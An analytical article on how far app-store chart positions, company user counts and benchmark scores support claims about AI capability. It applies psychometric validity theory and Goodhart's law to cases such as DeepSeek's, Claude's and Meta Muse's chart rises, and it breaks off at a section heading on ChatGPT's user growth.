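# App-store rankings, user numbers and saturated benchmarks as measures of AI progress

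## What the indicators are and what it means for one to be valid

Claims about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on indicators, numbers that people take as signs of something they cannot observe directly. News reports and company announcements rely especially on an app's place in a store's chart, a company's count of its users, and a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An indicator is valid if it supports the claim someone draws from it. The term "validity" comes from psychological testing, where researchers have argued over it for about a century.

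On 28 February 2026, Anthropic's AI assistant Claude became the top free iPhone app in Apple's US App Store. It had ranked about 42nd early that month, according to Gold's CNN report *Anthropic’s Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud*. The final jump came a day after the US government broke with Anthropic over limits on military use. Someone could cite the top ranking as evidence that many people downloaded Claude that day, that Claude was widely used, that it was a better model than its rivals, or that AI as a whole was advancing.

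The claim about downloads requires little more than that the chart roughly follow downloads, and a separate count supports it. The market research firm Sensor Tower found Claude ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time that week (*Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But rankings differed between stores. On Google Play, the store for Android phones, Claude was fifth and ChatGPT second on the Monday (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026).

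Wide use is a bigger claim. The people who downloaded Claude would have to keep opening it, and there would have to be many of them compared with the people who already had another assistant. But Similarweb, a web analytics company that Gold cites, put daily use of the ChatGPT app at more than 20 million and of Claude's at less than 2 million. A download chart counts new installs, and most ChatGPT users had already installed the app. ChatGPT was losing its share of daily use, mostly to Google's Gemini. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of US daily users among the top seven chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while Gemini's rose from about 13% to 25%. Gemini was fourth in the App Store on the weekend Claude reached the top.

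Inferring from a first-place ranking that a model is better assumes that people choose an app for the quality of its answers and can judge that quality. People who switched in protest at a defence contract were choosing for a different reason. At the time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the most advanced AI systems were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. Software developers might seem better judges, but their usage gave a different ranking. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) gives February figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax came first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifth. But this ranking also measures use, and price presumably affects it a good deal.

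An app's chart position is no evidence that AI is advancing, because some app ranks first every day, whether AI is progressing quickly or not at all. Measuring progress requires a standard that stays fixed while the models change.

### Capability, adoption, and which model

Much of the confusion comes from treating capability and adoption as the same thing. Capability is what an AI system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is how many people or organisations use a system, how often and for what. Either can change without the other. A model may become able to prove theorems that almost nobody needs proved, and a product can gain millions of users because it is preinstalled on phones. Apptopia makes a similar point about Gemini, which Google builds into Android and its search engine. Chart positions and user counts are mainly evidence of adoption,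 while benchmarks are mainly evidence of capability.

"AI can now do this" is also vague about which AI. A company may have a model it has not released. The best model on sale may require a subscription, while most people use the free version of an app. Free and paid versions also differ in features. Gold reports that, until the Monday after its rise, Claude could remember earlier conversations only for paying users. So it is a mistake to assume that ChatGPT's weekly users, who had recently passed 900 million, are all using a model that set a benchmark record. It is probably as common to make the opposite mistake and judge the limits of AI by a poor answer from a free chatbot.

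### What a benchmark consists of

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components of a benchmark: a problem that models are to solve, a standard dataset with one part for training and another for evaluation, a metric that turns answers into a score, and a public leaderboard that ranks the models. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The problem is to name the digit, and the metric is the share of evaluation images a model gets right. With $n$ images, and $s_i$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is

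$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i .$$

Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

In 1966 two leading AI researchers gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system, and promises of that kind went unmet for years. Frustrated, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, introduced this arrangement in the late 1980s by insisting on narrow problems, shared data and a test on examples the system had not seen. That made it possible to say which of two methods did better on one problem. Researchers now use such tests to support much broader claims, about "reasoning" for instance, which require a further inference from the tasks to the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, makes this inference explicit by separating the phenomenon from the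 task and the metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

Unlike the other indicators, a benchmark uses the same questions for every model, and anyone with the questions and access to the model can repeat the test. An app-store chart depends on what shoppers do and on the store's ranking formula. A user count is a company's own tally, based on its own definition of a user. Charts and user counts have the advantage of reflecting what people want to do with AI, whereas researchers choose the tasks in a benchmark. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

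### Validity of a test, or of a conclusion

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a psychologist should establish before publishing a test. Its main innovation was construct validity, which Cronbach and Meehl developed into a theory in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments, that a researcher postulates and assumes will show up in test performance. The question of construct validity arises when nothing outside the test settles who has the attribute.

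Cronbach and Meehl's worked example is a made-up test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.) The test predicts sweating, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety is open to dispute, because it could equally be measuring academic ambition. In further imaginary results, scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results support the anxiety interpretation over ambition.

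Benchmarks raise the same difficulty. A GSM8K score predicts fairly well how a model will do on similar problems, but Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that hardly anyone cares about that. People care whether the system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can price insurance or teach children. Borrowing the concept of construct validity from psychology carries a risk, because Cronbach and Meehl's constructs were attributes of people, and abilities that occur together in people may not do so in a language model. Kearns warns against assuming from the start that a model's behaviour fits our intuitions about human behaviour.

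Theorists still disagree about what the word "valid" applies to. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick holds that validity belongs to the meaning people give to test scores and the actions they base on them, not to the tests themselves. Michael Kane turned this into a method in which whoever interprets a score should spell out each inference that leads from the score to the conclusion, and then examine it. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) illustrates the method with twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing. Modest evidence is enough if a teacher uses the scores to see what students learned in the course, but a university needs much stronger evidence to treat the same scores as a measure of aptitude for statistics.

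Denny Borsboom and colleagues reject this view. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test, like the fact that a thermometer responds to temperature, and a test can be valid before anyone has evidence for it. *Frankenstein's validity monster* (Borsboom and Wijsen, 2016) objects that the rival view combines three questions: whether a test measures the attribute, whether we have grounds to think so, and whether it is right to use the test for some purpose. These questions call for different kinds of answer, so good evidence on one cannot make up for failure on another.

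Messick and Kane's approach works better for chart positions and user counts, because nobody built these numbers to measure what AI can do, so there is no intended attribute to check them against. The conclusions people draw from them can still be checked one by one. First place in the charts is good evidence that an app has many downloads, but poor evidence that its model is better. Borsboom's objection has more force for benchmarks. If language models have no single attribute that corresponds to the word "reasoning", a reasoning benchmark is not valid, even if its correlations look sensible. His definition also draws attention to how a score was produced, which matters a great deal because a model may have recalled an answer rather than worked it out.

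One can hold both views. Freiesleben and Zezulka do: they take Borsboom to be describing what validity is and Kane to be describing how we find out. They put the logic in one line,

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I ,$$

where $M$ is the measurement, $I$ the inference someone wants to draw, and $A$ the assumptions that would license it. In words, what must be true for this number to support this claim? They also give a four-step procedure for testing the assumptions.

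### Reliability and the kinds of evidence

To be valid, a measurement must first be reliable, meaning that it gives much the same result when repeated. Benchmark scores vary because models answer with some randomness and because the questions are a sample of those that researchers could have asked. With 200 independent questions and a model that gets 80% right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 2.8 percentage points, so a two-point lead may be due to chance. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. A reliable measurement can still be invalid. Everyone who opened the App Store chart that Saturday could see the same app in first place, but its rank did not measure the quality of the model.

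Evidence for validity itself comes in several kinds.

Content evidence concerns whether a test's tasks cover the construct it is meant to measure. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a high score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers. Messick calls this kind of gap in coverage construct underrepresentation.

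Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, as when two independent coding benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order.

Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not agree closely with measures of something else. If a benchmark for social bias ranks models the way reasoning benchmarks do, it may be measuring reasoning instead. Messick calls this problem construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. One of his examples is a reading test whose passage some candidates already know well. The equivalent in AI is contamination, when a model's training data includes benchmark questions or answers.

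Criterion evidence links a score to an outcome people care about. For a coding benchmark, that outcome could be the share of a company's bugs that each model fixes.

AI researchers have only recently begun to check for convergent and discriminant evidence on a large scale. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than a reasoning benchmark agrees with a knowledge benchmark. But rankings on capability benchmarks correlated about as strongly across concepts as within them. Correlations between safety benchmarks were often weak, even when the benchmarks shared a concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly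 with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

Cronbach and Meehl observed that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. Desai and colleagues face this problem with safety benchmarks. Two benchmarks may disagree because one is bad, or because their designers meant different and equally reasonable things by "safety", and there is hardly any validated benchmark to check them against. Psychology also began without a validated standard. Cronbach and Meehl compared its situation to the early thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It then proved so much more regular that it replaced that sense as the standard. In principle,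 a benchmark could likewise start from experts' impressions of which models are good, and experts could eventually use it to correct those impressions.

### Goodhart's law

An indicator can also become less valid over time. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score tracks an ability as long as having the ability is the main way to get the score. Once money or prestige depends on the score, people look for easier ways to raise it, and each one they find weakens the connection. For example, a developer can train a model on questions that closely resemble the benchmark's, and a company can increase its user count by adopting a looser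 definition of a user.

AI benchmarks are under a lot of this pressure. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says they both measure the field and govern it. A poor result on a DARPA speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped end it. A new machine learning method usually has to beat the previous best score to count as an advance.

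Yet Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and making a measure a target does not always spoil it. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize for protein structure prediction models that had far outperformed earlier methods on a benchmark challenge called CASP. Entrants to CASP predict unpublished structures, so about the only way to do well is to get better at predicting structures. By contrast, when a benchmark's questions and answers have been on the web for years, a developer can raise the score by improving the model or by letting it memorise the answers, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

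## How app-store charts rank apps and why AI apps have topped them

An app-store chart ranks one type of app in one store and one country. Apple and Google rank free apps separately from paid ones and games separately from other apps, and each category, such as Productivity, has its own chart. Neither store has a worldwide chart. "Number one in the App Store" therefore usually means first among free iPhone apps in the United States, and a claim that omits the chart can mislead. *Meta's Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Meta's new agent app, Muse, was second on the US iPhone chart, while its Android version was 338th in Google Play's Productivity category. Its rank among all Android apps can hardly have been higher.

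### What goes into a chart

Neither company publishes the formula for its charts. Apple explains how it orders search results, but that explanation doesn't cover the charts. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* lists as factors the number and quality of an app's ratings and reviews, its downloads, its launch date, and how well the words in its listing match the search query. Developers can also buy places among the results, which Apple marks as advertisements. Apple uses the top charts when it chooses apps to suggest on the Search tab, so a high chart position brings an app some exposure outside the chart.

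The only accounts of how the charts rank apps are outsiders' inferences. *Paying Incumbents and Customers to Enter an Industry* (Bresnahan, Li and Yin, 2016) reports that developers commonly believed Apple gave most weight to each day's downloads. Apptopia, a company that sells estimates of app downloads and use, thinks this stopped being true around 2014, because publishers could buy their way to the top of a chart based on downloads alone. Its *App store rank explained* lists three main factors: how many new users an app gains, how often and how long people use it, and how fast its downloads and use are growing. Apptopia believes that both stores average these over four to seven days, and that ratings, reviews and uninstalls matter less.

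The evidence that app-store charts count use as well as new downloads comes mostly from Instagram's ranking. Instagram was in the US top 20 nearly every day for two years, although most Americans who wanted it already had it. Apptopia argues that new downloads alone could not have kept it there.

 

This argument is weaker because people change phones. Someone who buys a new phone installs Instagram again, and if Apple counts those installs, the same pattern could appear even if the ranking ignored use. The AI cases of 2026 also suggest that use counts for little next to a burst of new downloads. ChatGPT had more than ten times as many daily users as Claude when Claude passed it, and Muse was fourth on the day after its launch, when hardly anyone had used it. A plain seven-day average of downloads would also have ranked Muse lower, since it had none for most of that week.

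The iPhone chart also seems to change more from day to day than the Android chart. Apptopia compared apps' positions on one day in August 2021 with their positions the day before, and found the App Store slightly more volatile than Google Play, especially for apps that were rising fast. A case from April 2026 fits this pattern. Within a day of Meta releasing a model called Muse Spark, its existing Meta AI app climbed 52 places into the US App Store's top five. Index.vn (2026) cites Sensor Tower estimates that the app's US downloads rose 87% on iPhone and 3% on Android on the day of the release.

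### How many downloads a rank represents

A chart gives an order without amounts, and developers seldom publish their download figures. Researchers have therefore tried to work out how many downloads each rank stands for. Studies that had some developers' private figures found that the logarithm of an app's downloads falls in roughly a straight line as the logarithm of its rank increases, as Bresnahan and colleagues note. Garg and Telang estimated the line from public data for paid iPhone apps in 2011:

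$$\text{downloads} = b \times \text{rank}^{-a}, \qquad a \approx 0.944, \quad b \approx 52{,}958 .$$

Here $b$ is the estimate for the app in first place, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The exponent $a$ sets how quickly downloads fall further down the list. If $a$ were exactly 1, second place would get half the downloads of first and tenth place a tenth. To compare first place with rank $r$, divide one by the other. The $b$ cancels, which leaves $r^{a}$:

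$$2^{0.944} \approx 1.9, \qquad 42^{0.944} \approx 34, \qquad 200^{0.944} \approx 150 .$$

The top-ranked app gets about 1.9 times as many downloads as the second, 34 times as many as the 42nd and 150 times as many as the 200th. An app needs a bit more than four times its downloads to climb from 200th to 42nd, and then another 34-fold increase to reach first. The number of places an app climbs is therefore a poor measure of how much its downloads grew.

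These numbers illustrate only the shape of a chart today. They describe paid apps, but most apps, including all the AI apps discussed here, are free to download. The App Store served far fewer phones in 2011, so $b$ must be out of date. Apple has probably changed its formula since then, so $a$ may be out of date too.

Recent estimates suggest that downloads differ less between the top ranks of the free chart than the 2011 formula implies. Ariel (2026), in *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April*, estimates that the three most downloaded apps on the App Store worldwide in April 2026 were ChatGPT (15.5 million downloads), Gemini (15.4 million) and Claude (10.9 million). By the formula, the first app should have had 1.9 times the downloads of the second and 2.8 times those of the third, but the estimated ratios were 1.01 and 1.4. Worldwide monthly totals smooth over daily and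 national variation, so this is not a fair test of a daily US chart. But Meta AI's climb in April 2026 supports the same conclusion. It rose 52 places, from around 57th to fifth, which by the formula would require roughly ten times the downloads. Sensor Tower estimates that its downloads less than doubled, though this covers only the day of the release, and the app may have gained more downloads before the chart caught up. Either downloads differ less between ranks on the free chart than on the old paid one, or Apple gives extra credit for sudden growth. In both cases an app can reach the top few places with a smaller increase in downloads than the formula suggests.

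### Where download estimates come from

Almost every download figure in news about AI apps is an estimate by a firm such as Sensor Tower, Appfigures or Apptopia. Apptopia says it has data from the analytics dashboards of more than 125,000 apps and works backwards from the stores' rankings to estimate downloads for millions of others. Presumably it uses the dashboards to work out how many downloads a given rank corresponded to on a given day, then applies that to apps whose dashboards it cannot see.

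When an app rises in the chart, the model raises its estimated downloads, so the method itself produces some of the agreement between rank and estimated downloads. Apptopia writes that providers in its industry generally use several days of past data to estimate one day, which suggests that its competitors use similar methods. Sensor Tower's download figures are still useful evidence about Claude, but weaker than a count from Anthropic or Apple would be.

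Apptopia, a vendor assessing its own product, puts its margin of error at 20% for absolute numbers and says it is better at trends, growth rates and market shares. If Appfigures, which produced the April figures, has a similar margin, ChatGPT's 15.5 million could be as low as 12.4 million and Claude's 10.9 million as high as 13.1 million, so even the order of first and third would be uncertain. But an error of that size is much too small to explain a tripling of downloads over a few weeks.

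### Rank and quality

Suppose that a chart measured downloads perfectly. There would still be several reasons not to treat it as a ranking of quality.

App-store charts influence the demand they measure. People find apps by looking at the top lists, so an app that does well becomes more visible and then does better. Octavian Carare showed in 2012 that an app's chart position itself raises demand for it. Of two equally good apps, the one that has a lucky first week can end up well ahead. AI apps that reach first place also get press coverage, which makes them even more visible.

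Developers know about this feedback and pay to start it. Bresnahan and colleagues studied a platform that rewarded people for installing particular apps with tokens they could exchange for gift cards. Most of these people never seriously used the apps, and some removed them as soon as they had their reward. Developers bought these downloads only to get their apps onto a top list, where real customers would see them. Bresnahan and colleagues compare this to payola in the music business.

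Their data cover 193 days in 2014 and 2015 and 344 charting apps whose developers bought downloads. In a simple comparison, an extra $100 in rewards to users was associated with a 13.6% better rank the next day. Much of that difference arose because developers of better apps tended to buy more downloads, and the figure fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared each app only with itself on other days. Developers paid the platform about three times what users received, so $100 of a developer's money improved an app's rank by about 2.2%, or two places for an app ranked 100th. If the effect held for larger sums, moving from 100th to 50th would have cost about $3,100. Some developers were probably also buying downloads on other platforms on the same days, so the true price was probably higher. Apptopia thinks the stores have since made such purchases less effective, but developers can still buy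 installs through ordinary advertising, which no store tries to stop.

A study from China shows most clearly how much an app's popularity can differ from how well users like it. In *Voting with Their Feet*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2016) used five months of records from Wandoujia, an Android app store, covering downloads, updates and removals on more than 17 million devices. They took 1,423 apps that had clearly more likes than dislikes, or the reverse, and ranked them by number of downloads and by share of likes. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.24, on a scale where 1 means they match, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If you picked two of these apps at random, the one with more downloads would be the less liked about 62% of the time. Ranking by number of users matched the ranking by likes no better.

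The negative relation came from apps with fewer than about 1,000 downloads, so it does not mean that the apps at the top of a chart are bad. Above 10,000 downloads the relation was weakly positive, and a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list produced a score of 0.86 out of 1. AI apps that compete for first place are all in this upper range. The share of likes is also an unreliable measure of quality. For apps with at least five ratings on Wandoujia, the correlation between their ratings there and on Google Play was only 0.35.

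People's actions after downloading an app were more informative. Li and colleagues found that users tended to like apps that people removed and later reinstalled. Adding simple counts of updates and removals per device raised tau from −0.24 to 0.09, which is still low but has the right sign. A chart that mainly counts new downloads omits most of this information.

Star ratings hardly follow chart position either. In a 60-day sample from 2021, Apptopia found that an average of 192.5 of the top 200 US iPhone apps had four stars or more. It concludes that a high rating matters for getting into the top 200. That may be true, but checking it would require knowing how many apps outside the top 200 have four stars or more. Within the list, the average rank of the highly rated apps was 101.5, almost exactly the middle. The average had to be close to the middle because nearly every app on the list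 was highly rated, so knowing that an app has at least four stars doesn't help predict whether it ranks 5th or 150th.

### Use that no chart records

App-store charts also don't count the use of AI systems in web browsers, inside other companies' software or through employers' contracts. Apptopia's figures for Microsoft's Copilot, for example, cover only the consumer app, not the separate product that businesses use inside Microsoft's office software. InternetUA's *Застосунок Meta Muse посів друге місце в App Store США* (2026) points out that Sensor Tower's estimate of Muse's downloads leaves out its use on the web and in WhatsApp. Google Play does not operate in mainland China, so Android users there get their apps from other stores, which have included Wandoujia. The usual Western charts therefore miss a large part of the audience for Chinese AI apps.

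The gaps matter most when use changes in one channel but not in the others. On 1 March 2026, the Claude app's second day at the top of the US iPhone chart, US visits to Claude's website were only 6% higher than a week earlier (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

### DeepSeek, January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and by 27 January the company's app was the top free iPhone app in the United States. R1 was a reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. In DeepSeek's published tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, one of the best reasoning models at the time. DeepSeek also let anyone download and run R1.

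Of the chart rises discussed here, DeepSeek's was the most closely connected to a model, because people installed the app to try R1, which was in the news. But price was part of the attraction, since R1 was free in the app while OpenAI charged for o1. The app had also come out only that month, so nearly everyone who wanted it still had to download it. On 27 January, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell by about 17% as investors wondered whether AI would need fewer chips than they had thought. The crash put DeepSeek on front pages, which must have led many people to download the app.

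### Claude, February and March 2026

Accounts of Claude's rise to first place on 28 February give its starting rank as either 42nd or 131st, and both are correct, for different dates. Lee, an analyst at Sensor Tower, puts Claude 124th on 28 January, and Slashdot quotes Sensor Tower data that put it 131st on 30 January. It was 42nd shortly before Anthropic's advertisements during the Super Bowl, the American football final, on 8 February. By the 2011 formula, an app in 42nd place has about three times the downloads of one in 131st.

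Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that Claude had stayed in the top ten ever since those advertisements, but this is inconsistent with the chart data. Claude was in the top ten by 13 February (Perez, 2026, *Anthropic's Super Bowl ads mocking AI with ads helped push Claude's app*), but on 22 February it was more than 20 places below first. It then climbed again, and Digital Today gives its position for several days of that week.

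| Date in 2026 | Claude's rank, free US iPhone apps | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 124th | Lee |
| 30 January | 131st | Slashdot |
| Shortly before 8 February | 42nd | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| By 13 February | Top ten | Perez |
| 22 February | Below 20th | Lee |
| 25 February | 6th | Digital Today |
| 26 February | 4th | Digital Today |
| 28 February | 2nd, then 1st | Digital Today, Lee |

So there were two rises with a dip between them, and they probably had different causes.

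The first came in early February, when Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisement made fun of OpenAI's plan to put advertising into ChatGPT. Ariel (2026), in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, estimates Claude's downloads at about 63,000 a day in mid-January, 116,000 once Anthropic began previewing the advertisement, more than 170,000 on the day of the game and 225,000 on 17 February. Downloads of rival apps were flat or falling in the week of the game, so the rise did not come from a general increase in interest in AI. Ariel credits the advertisement, while Perez credits both the advertisement and Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic had just released. The two came too close together for their effects to be separated by date. Downloads peaked nine days after the game, which is rather late for a television advertisement. Ariel attributes this to word of mouth and press coverage, but people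 would also have recommended a new model that they liked.

The second rise came at the end of the month, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Lee estimates that Claude's US downloads grew by 37% on 27 February, the day the government broke with the company, and by a further 51% on the 28th, slightly more than doubling in two days. ChatGPT's downloads rose 14% and then fell 13%, which left them about where they had been. On the 28th, after OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate. Reports from that weekend attribute the changes to the dispute rather than to a new model, and Opus 4.6 was at least two weeks old by then.

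Claude rose from fourth place to first by doubling its downloads while ChatGPT's stayed level. Under the 2011 formula, Claude's downloads would have had to nearly quadruple, which is another sign that the top of the free chart is flatter than the formula implies. Claude also reached first place before it led in estimated US downloads. Sensor Tower has it passing ChatGPT only on 2 March, and Apptopia has ChatGPT ahead on 28 February and 1 March. This is probably because these figures combine iPhones and Android phones. The Philadelphia Inquirer, using Sensor Tower's data, dates Claude's lead to Saturday 28 February on iPhones and to Monday 2 March on all US phones. Apple's formula may also have given Claude extra credit for fast growth.

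Apptopia attributes Claude's success largely to product improvements and paid install campaigns rather than to the dispute, and notes that the app had been gaining since late January. It also reports that Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using the app, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026. These factors explain the climb from about 130th into the top 50, most of which happened before the dispute was in the headlines, but not why downloads doubled on those two days. The dispute probably accounts for the last few places of the climb, which were the ones reported in the news.

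Interest continued afterwards. Claude was on course for about 5 million downloads worldwide in February and had 20 million in April, by Ariel's estimate. A weekend's protest by American users is unlikely to account for that increase directly, although the publicity may have helped. The April total and the fall in churn are better evidence than the day in first place that people found Claude useful.

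### Muse, September 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. The app is an agent, meaning it carries out tasks for its user, such as sending emails or booking travel, and can keep working after the user closes it. It ranked fourth on the US iPhone chart on 9 September and second on 10 September, by which time it had about 83,000 US iPhone downloads. It had reached first place by 18 September (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*) and was still ahead of ChatGPT on 22 September (Revell, 2026, *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download*).

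Although Muse reached second place, its 83,000 downloads were a slow start by Meta's standards. Sunil compares it with Threads, Meta's text-based social network, which had more than 4.3 million US downloads on its first day, and with the Meta AI app, which had 108,000 at its debut. ChatGPT's iPhone app, which also launched only in the United States, passed 500,000 in less than a week. If the 83,000 came over about two days, Muse reached second place with roughly 40,000 a day. In April, Meta AI had about 46,000 US iPhone downloads on the day it began climbing into the top five. The number of downloads needed for a given rank evidently varies with what else people are installing that week.

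Meta had also released a new model, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September, just before the launch. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that its improvements would be useful for personal agents. Muse runs on the latest generation of models developed under Wang, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). People would soon stop using an agent that kept making mistakes with their email and travel, so better models may well have made the product possible. But Muse was already second in the chart on its second day, before anyone could have known how reliable it was.

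Promotion is a simpler explanation for much of what followed. Sensor Tower estimates that Meta spent 23% of its advertising money on Muse in September and 39% in the first part of October. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that the app passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done. No one knows how many downloads it would have had with an ordinary advertising budget.

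### Which rises carried news about capability

An app's rise in the charts is evidence about its model's capability to the extent that people downloaded the app because of something new the model could do. To judge whether they did, it helps to look at when the app rose and whether anything else explains the rise well.

DeepSeek's rise passes this test best. The model came first, the publicity was largely about its abilities, and the company was little known in the United States beforehand. Meta AI's jump in April 2026 is a smaller case of the same kind, since the app had been on the market for some time and rose 52 places within a day of receiving a new model, Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that Muse Spark matched its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power. That would be a real technical advance, but few people can have installed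 the app for that reason, and the publicity around the release would have had some effect on its ranking whatever the model was like.

Claude's rise in early February may have given slight evidence of AI progress, because Opus 4.6 arrived at about the same time as the advertisement. Its final climb to first place gave almost none, since Claude could do the same things on 28 February as a week earlier. The news about Muse was that Meta had started selling an agent to the general public, which anyone could learn from the launch announcement. Muse's chart position also showed that tens of thousands of Americans were curious enough to install it.

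Even in DeepSeek's case, the chart showed only that news of the model had reached the public. It could not show whether R1 was much better than earlier models, slightly better, or no better apart from being free. People had to test the model to find that out, which they could do because DeepSeek had published it.

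## What announced user numbers count

A download chart counts people who have just installed an app, so companies that want to show lasting use announce user numbers. In 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, Google reported 1 billion monthly users for Gemini, and Meta said more than 10 million people had set up Muse accounts. Each company counted for itself, and their counting rules differ too much to compare the figures directly.

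### From activity to a headline

A user count starts as a log of requests to a company's servers. The company must decide what counts as use, for example whether to count everyone who opens the app or only those who ask it something. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) takes the stricter approach and counts people as active users if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. This rule applies to OpenAI's research data, which exclude users under 18. The headline totals presumably include teenagers and may differ in other ways too.

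The company then has to work out which requests came from the same user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, explains how OpenAI did this in 2025. OpenAI counted distinct email addresses for people who signed in, and browser cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning browser, for everyone else. Someone with a work account and a private account therefore counts as two users, and so does someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without signing in. Chatterji and colleagues expect the count to exceed the number of people "somewhat", but they don't estimate by how much. Families that share an account lower the count, though probably by less than these duplicates raise it.

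Announcements easily conflate accounts with people. Chatterji and colleagues equate 700 million weekly users with nearly 10% of the world's adults and mention duplicate accounts only in a footnote. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) refers to "more than 1 billion people". The footnote resurfaced on social media in December 2026, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports no proof that OpenAI manipulated its numbers and no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people they represent.

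The company also decides which products to include in its user count. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the current version of its research data, covers the free plan and the paid plans that individuals buy. It omits business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A company could also count people who use its model inside another product, such as a search engine, and many of them may not know they are using it.

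### Daily, weekly and monthly totals

The period over which users are counted can matter more than all of this. Suppose an app has 870 million users, of whom 100 million use it every day, 210 million once a week and 560 million once every four weeks. The weekly and four-weekly users are spread evenly across the days.

| Users (millions) | On an average day | In an average week | In four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
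| Every day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Once a week | 30 | 210 | 210 |
| Once every four weeks | 20 | 140 | 560 |
| Total | 150 | 450 | 870 |

The company could truthfully announce 150 million daily users, 450 million weekly users or 870 million monthly users. Suppose it announces the monthly figure and a rival announces 500 million weekly users. The rival looks much smaller but has more weekly users. Readers can't rank the apps from these headlines, because the headlines would be the same if all 870 million people used the first app every week, which would put it well ahead.

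There is an exception. Everyone who is active in a week is also active in the month that contains it, so a monthly total $M$ is at least as large as the average weekly total $W$. Over four weeks it can be at most four times as large, which would happen if each week brought entirely different people:

$$W \le M \le 4W .$$

If one app has more weekly users than another has monthly users, it is ahead on both measures, as long as the companies otherwise count in the same way. For example, ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and Gemini has 1 billion monthly users. The size of ChatGPT's lead is unknown because Gemini could have anywhere from 250 million to 1 billion users in a typical week. ChatGPT's weekly audience could therefore be anywhere from a fifth larger to almost five times as large.

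### ChatGPT, from 100 million to 1.2 billion

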